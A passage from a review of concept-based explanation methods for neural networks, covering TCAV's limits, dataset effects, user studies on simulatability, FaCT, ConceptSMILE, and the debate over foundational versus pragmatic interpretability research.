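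TCAV can detect this only with suitable examples. If every example of the fourth concept also shows the first, the classifier will probably divide its weight between the two entries, and the score will be 1. If the examples show the fourth concept alone, the CAV will be (0, 0, 0, 1) and every sensitivity will be zero.

Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe a similar case from work by Goyal and colleagues. A network learned to distinguish vertical from horizontal lines, but in the training images the vertical lines were red and the horizontal ones green. Colour would receive a high TCAV score even if the network relied only on the direction of the lines. Goyal and colleagues instead generate pairs of inputs that differ in one concept and calculate the causal concept effect:

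average output with the concept made present − average output with the concept made absent.

The majority network answers "yes" in 75% of cases when the first concept is made present and in 25% when it is made absent, so the concept's effect on the answer is 0.5. The copy's effect is zero, provided that the copy can be changed without changing the original, which is easy in a toy network but often very hard in a photograph.

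### The same network explained with different photographs

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines how much explanations depend on the image dataset that supplies the concepts. It explains a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k, which has 19,733 photographs with labelled objects, and once with Pascal, which has 10,103.

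One type of explanation was a weighted sum of the labelled objects, fitted to reproduce the network's answers. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the labels came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. With Pascal, dogs also had a high weight for "cornfield". Network Dissection, an older method that names individual units after the objects they respond to, gave 60 of 123 units very different names depending on the dataset. For example, it identified one unit as a pool table detector with ADE20k and as a horse detector with Pascal.

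For TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the CAVs for 32 concepts that occurred often enough in both Pascal and ADE20k. The classifiers recognised their concepts fairly well, but the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so they were almost perpendicular. A likely cause is that the collections show the concepts in different proportions and settings. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

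The figure of 0.08 probably exaggerates the effect of the dataset, because part of the difference may be noise. In the tests of FastCAV, support vector machines produced quite different CAVs for the same concept even when only the random images changed, though that was in a different network with a much larger layer. Two dissimilar CAVs can also have the same score. In the majority network, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular and both score 1.

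Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using concept images that resemble the network's training data, but they admit this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first recognises the bed and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this can't be right if beds are harder to recognise than bedrooms. To check, they trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the features of a standard image network and compared the classifiers' precision with that of the networks that recognise the classes.

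The median score was 7.6% for the concepts commonly used to explain scenes and 37.5% for the scenes. On the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts in the scene's explanation was harder to learn than the scene. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

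These gaps partly result from the measure. To compare common and rare labels fairly, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated precision as if every concept were as rare as a class, which for the birds meant one image in 200. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the birds with black wings and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If one bird in ten has black wings, 47% of the flagged birds have them, but if only one in 200 did, the share would be about 4%. The class scores also came from networks trained to predict those classes, whereas the concept scores came from a linear classifier on features learned for a different task. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models, trained on concept labels throughout, predicted the concepts in the same bird dataset well.

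The argument about the order of recognition is still sound for post-hoc explanations. If a concept is hard to read from a network that easily recognises the class, the network is unlikely to use that concept as a step towards recognising the class, and the two may only be correlated. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat learnability as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

### How many concepts people can use

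Koh and colleagues' bird model has 112 concepts, and Network Dissection chooses from more than a thousand. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out how many concepts are practical. Each participant saw ten photographs, marked which concepts from a list were present, and saw the resulting scores for four classes. A separate group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

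| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Time per image | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Guessing among four classes would give 25%, so the concepts helped, but hardly more than the example images, which took less time. With about 31 people per group and such varied individual results, the difference of 4.8 percentage points could easily be chance.

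For the concept groups, the last column is based on the class that scored highest given the concepts participants had marked, not on the participants' own guesses. The experimenters also used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the network's answer. Anyone who marked every concept correctly would therefore have reached 100%, so all the errors came from people failing to recognise concepts. In practice, errors in the explanation would add to these.

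Told how often explanations of each size matched the network, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have at most 32 concepts. The evidence for this exact limit is weak, because accuracy was about the same for 8 and 32 concepts and nobody tried to use more than 32. Participants also had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a bug might accept a longer list. Still, the result favours short formulas like those of the entropy network over a weighted sum of 112 concepts.

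### Whether explanations help people predict a network

Someone who understands a network should be able to predict its output for a new input. Researchers call this ability simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) separates two tasks. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for a changed version of the input. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the study measured each person's accuracy before and after seeing them. People rated a combination of explanation types among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions, so users' ratings are a poor substitute for testing their predictions.

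Earlier results were mostly discouraging too. According to the review in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), none of five explanation methods definitely helped people predict a text classifier's output when they saw the explanations only while learning how it behaved. Saliency maps did not help people predict the output of a network that answers questions about pictures, even though people could see the maps throughout. One study found some explanations of text classifiers useful.

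Tests of CRAFT and ACE gave mixed results for concept-based explanations. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reported a much worse result on the related task of finding out which features a network relies on.

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks were also correlated with the kind of animal, but the background was not. Because the pictures were artificial, they could change one attribute at a time and measure its effect on the trained network. Changing the legs reversed the network's prediction for 42% of images, and changing the colour did so for 7%.

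Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw concepts from a matrix factorisation similar to ICE's, each shown as highlighted regions in five images. Another saw counterfactual images, in which an animal gradually changes until the network's output switches to the other class. A control group saw 50 images sorted by the network's output, with no explanation. Of the 240 people who completed the study, 192 gave usable answers.

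The control group was right 80.8% of the time and the counterfactual group 84.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The concept group was right only about 32% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the concepts had misled people. Many expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, which can't show whether colour, shape or legs matter. Only 19% correctly judged the background to be irrelevant.

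The task was particularly hard for this kind of explanation. Sixt and colleagues designed the attributes to occupy the same pixels, and they predicted before the study that concepts would do worse than the control condition. The concepts were also only weakly correlated with the network's output. TCAV might have done better, because an analyst could have tested "red animal" directly. But an analyst looking for an unknown bias would not know to test it, and automatic concept discovery is meant for such cases.

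Such studies are slow and expensive. *ConSim* (2025) proposes replacing human users with a language model, which receives the explanation and has to predict the classifier's outputs. This tests the choice of concepts, their importance scores and their descriptions together, since a fault in any of them could lead to wrong predictions. *ConSim* claims to be the first application of simulatability to concept-based explanations, but the tests of CRAFT and TreeICE had already asked people to predict a network's outputs from its concepts. A language model may easily use a list of 100 concepts that would be too long for a person, so its success would not show that people can use the explanation.

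### FaCT: contributions that add up

In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) try to remove the gap between discovered concepts and the network's computation by building a network that makes its predictions from those concepts, which nobody has to label. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activation into 8,192 or 16,384 possible concepts, with at most 32 active at each position. The layers above receive only the activation rebuilt from these concepts.

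The layers themselves are of a special type called B-cos. If the weights *w* of a unit have length 1, its output is

|cos(w, x)|^(B−1) · (w · x),

where cos(*w*, *x*) measures how well the input lines up with the weights. With B = 2 and a cosine of 0.5, for example, the unit outputs half the ordinary weighted sum. For any one input, the factor in front is just a number, so each layer amounts to a weighted sum without a constant, and so do several layers in a row. As a result, the logit is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of contributions from the pixels.

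This precision lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the logit and the accuracy fell faster than with the gradient-based or Sobol rankings from earlier work. The deletion test is necessary even though the contributions add up exactly, because the factors depend on the input. Removing a concept therefore also changes the weights of the others, and the logit need not fall by that concept's contribution.

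They also measured whether each concept responds to similar things in different images, using a separate vision model to judge similarity. In one comparison, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 and the individual channels of a B-cos network scored 0.09. Thirty-eight volunteers also rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than single channels. But single channels are a weak baseline, and the volunteers did not have to use the concepts to predict anything.

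All these tests come from FaCT's developers, who ran the deletion test on FaCT, the model they designed their contribution measure for. The test shows that the contributions describe FaCT well, but not that FaCT's concepts resemble those of an ordinary network already in use.

Unlike ACE, FaCT shares its concepts between classes. In one of FaCT's examples, a model mistook a basketball photograph for volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits. A jersey may therefore be very important for "basketball", as ACE found in a different network, but of little use for telling basketball from volleyball.

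### ConceptSMILE: checking the concept values

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier step, whether a system's concept values respond to the right part of the image. The study used 40 photographs of the retina, ten from each of four datasets, and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The concept values came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from a vision-language model, which answered a fixed question about each concept.

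They made 50 altered versions of each photograph, blacking out some of its roughly seven regions in each version, and recorded how much each concept value changed. They then trained a separate model to predict the changes from which regions were black. It explained about 85% of the variation for MedSAM and 51% for the vision-language model, so MedSAM's responses were more predictable.

Some responses were predictable but inappropriate. Hiding more of the blood vessels should change the value for "blood vessels" more. Across the four datasets, the correlation between the amount hidden and the change in value was 0.58 to 0.71 for the vision-language model and 0.13 to 0.50 for MedSAM, although MedSAM is designed to outline structures. The effects of irrelevant marks also varied widely. Adding a date to the picture left MedSAM's explanation for the optic disc almost unchanged, with an overlap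 of at least 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, but adding a hospital logo reduced the overlap to 0.45 in one dataset.

These results support auditing each concept separately, but the study is small. Several accuracy figures for the vision-language model also match, to four decimal places, figures for a different measure on other datasets, which suggests a copying error. The study did not test TCAV, ACE or a bottleneck model, and no diagnosis depended on the concepts, so it can show that a value for "lesion" responds to the wrong region but not whether a classifier uses that value. Mollapour and colleagues had also wanted to include Google's Gemini, but the many altered images appeared to trigger the provider's usage restrictions. Outside auditors of other commercial models may meet the same obstacle.

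### Foundations first, or practical use

The tests above measure fidelity, completeness, consistency, agreement with known causes and usefulness to people. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another, and researchers disagree about how to handle this.

In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should have decided what an explanation should achieve before producing methods. They used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and found a formal definition of the goal in only 11%. User studies were equally rare, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Concept-based explanation, including sparse autoencoders, was the most common topic, at 31%. The percentages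 are approximate, since only 25 of the language model's answers were compared with those of human readers, and 88% of them agreed.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 24% had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Yet 76% had found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

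Moshkovitz and colleagues ask researchers to state precisely what an explanation is for and to make claims that an experiment could refute. Concept-based methods do poorly by this standard, because many papers promise "human-understandable concepts" without defining a concept. One objection is that deep learning succeeded long before there was a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had predictive accuracy as a clear measure of progress, and that explanation research has nothing comparable.

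In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose practical use as that measure. They call work actionable if its insights lead people to make decisions that serve a goal outside interpretability research and that they would not otherwise have made. They grade it by how concretely it specifies the action and how well experiments support the action's benefit. Their examples include concept bottleneck models, because an expert can use the concepts to control the prediction, and a study in which concept vectors from a chess program helped teach human players new ideas. They expect a method to beat simpler alternatives, and they cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did.

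*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Nanda's team had tried to reverse-engineer the computation inside networks. It now measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the safety problems it wants to solve. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasises tasks that researchers can test on today's models.

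The two positions have much in common. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want researchers to test explanations on specific tasks with the people who will use them, and do not call for a halt to new methods. Orgad and colleagues accept exploratory work with no immediate use, and they too think the field lacks evaluation criteria rather than methods. The two groups disagree mainly about whether a precise claim or a demonstrated benefit should come first.

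In the majority network, "the first concept is important" is true in three senses: the concept raises the logit, it helps recover the answer, and changing it can reverse the answer. A claim of importance therefore needs to specify which sense is meant. Which explanation is better depends on its purpose. An analyst who wants to know whether a concept is missing needs a measure of completeness or fidelity, since even a TCAV score of 1 doesn't show this. A doctor who wants to correct a misread X-ray needs a model that responds properly to the correction, which a high completeness score doesn't guarantee.

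Testing whether a method helps its users can reveal failures that technical measures miss. Sixt and colleagues could not have learned from a reconstruction error that their concepts would mislead people. Orgad and colleagues go further and treat a successful application as evidence that an insight reflects how the model works. That inference is less secure, because editing a network along a direction can change its answer through a pathway the network had not been using.

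Practical tests can also mislead researchers. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response to Nanda's essay, broadly supports the pragmatic approach but warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it may drift from the real goal. The comparison of TreeICE with ICE suggests how this could happen. TreeICE's decision tree helped people predict the network better than ICE's weighted sum did, even though the tree agreed with the network less often. Researchers would therefore prefer TreeICE if they judged explanations only by how well people predicted the network, and ICE if they judged only by fidelity, even though people found ICE's explanation harder to use.
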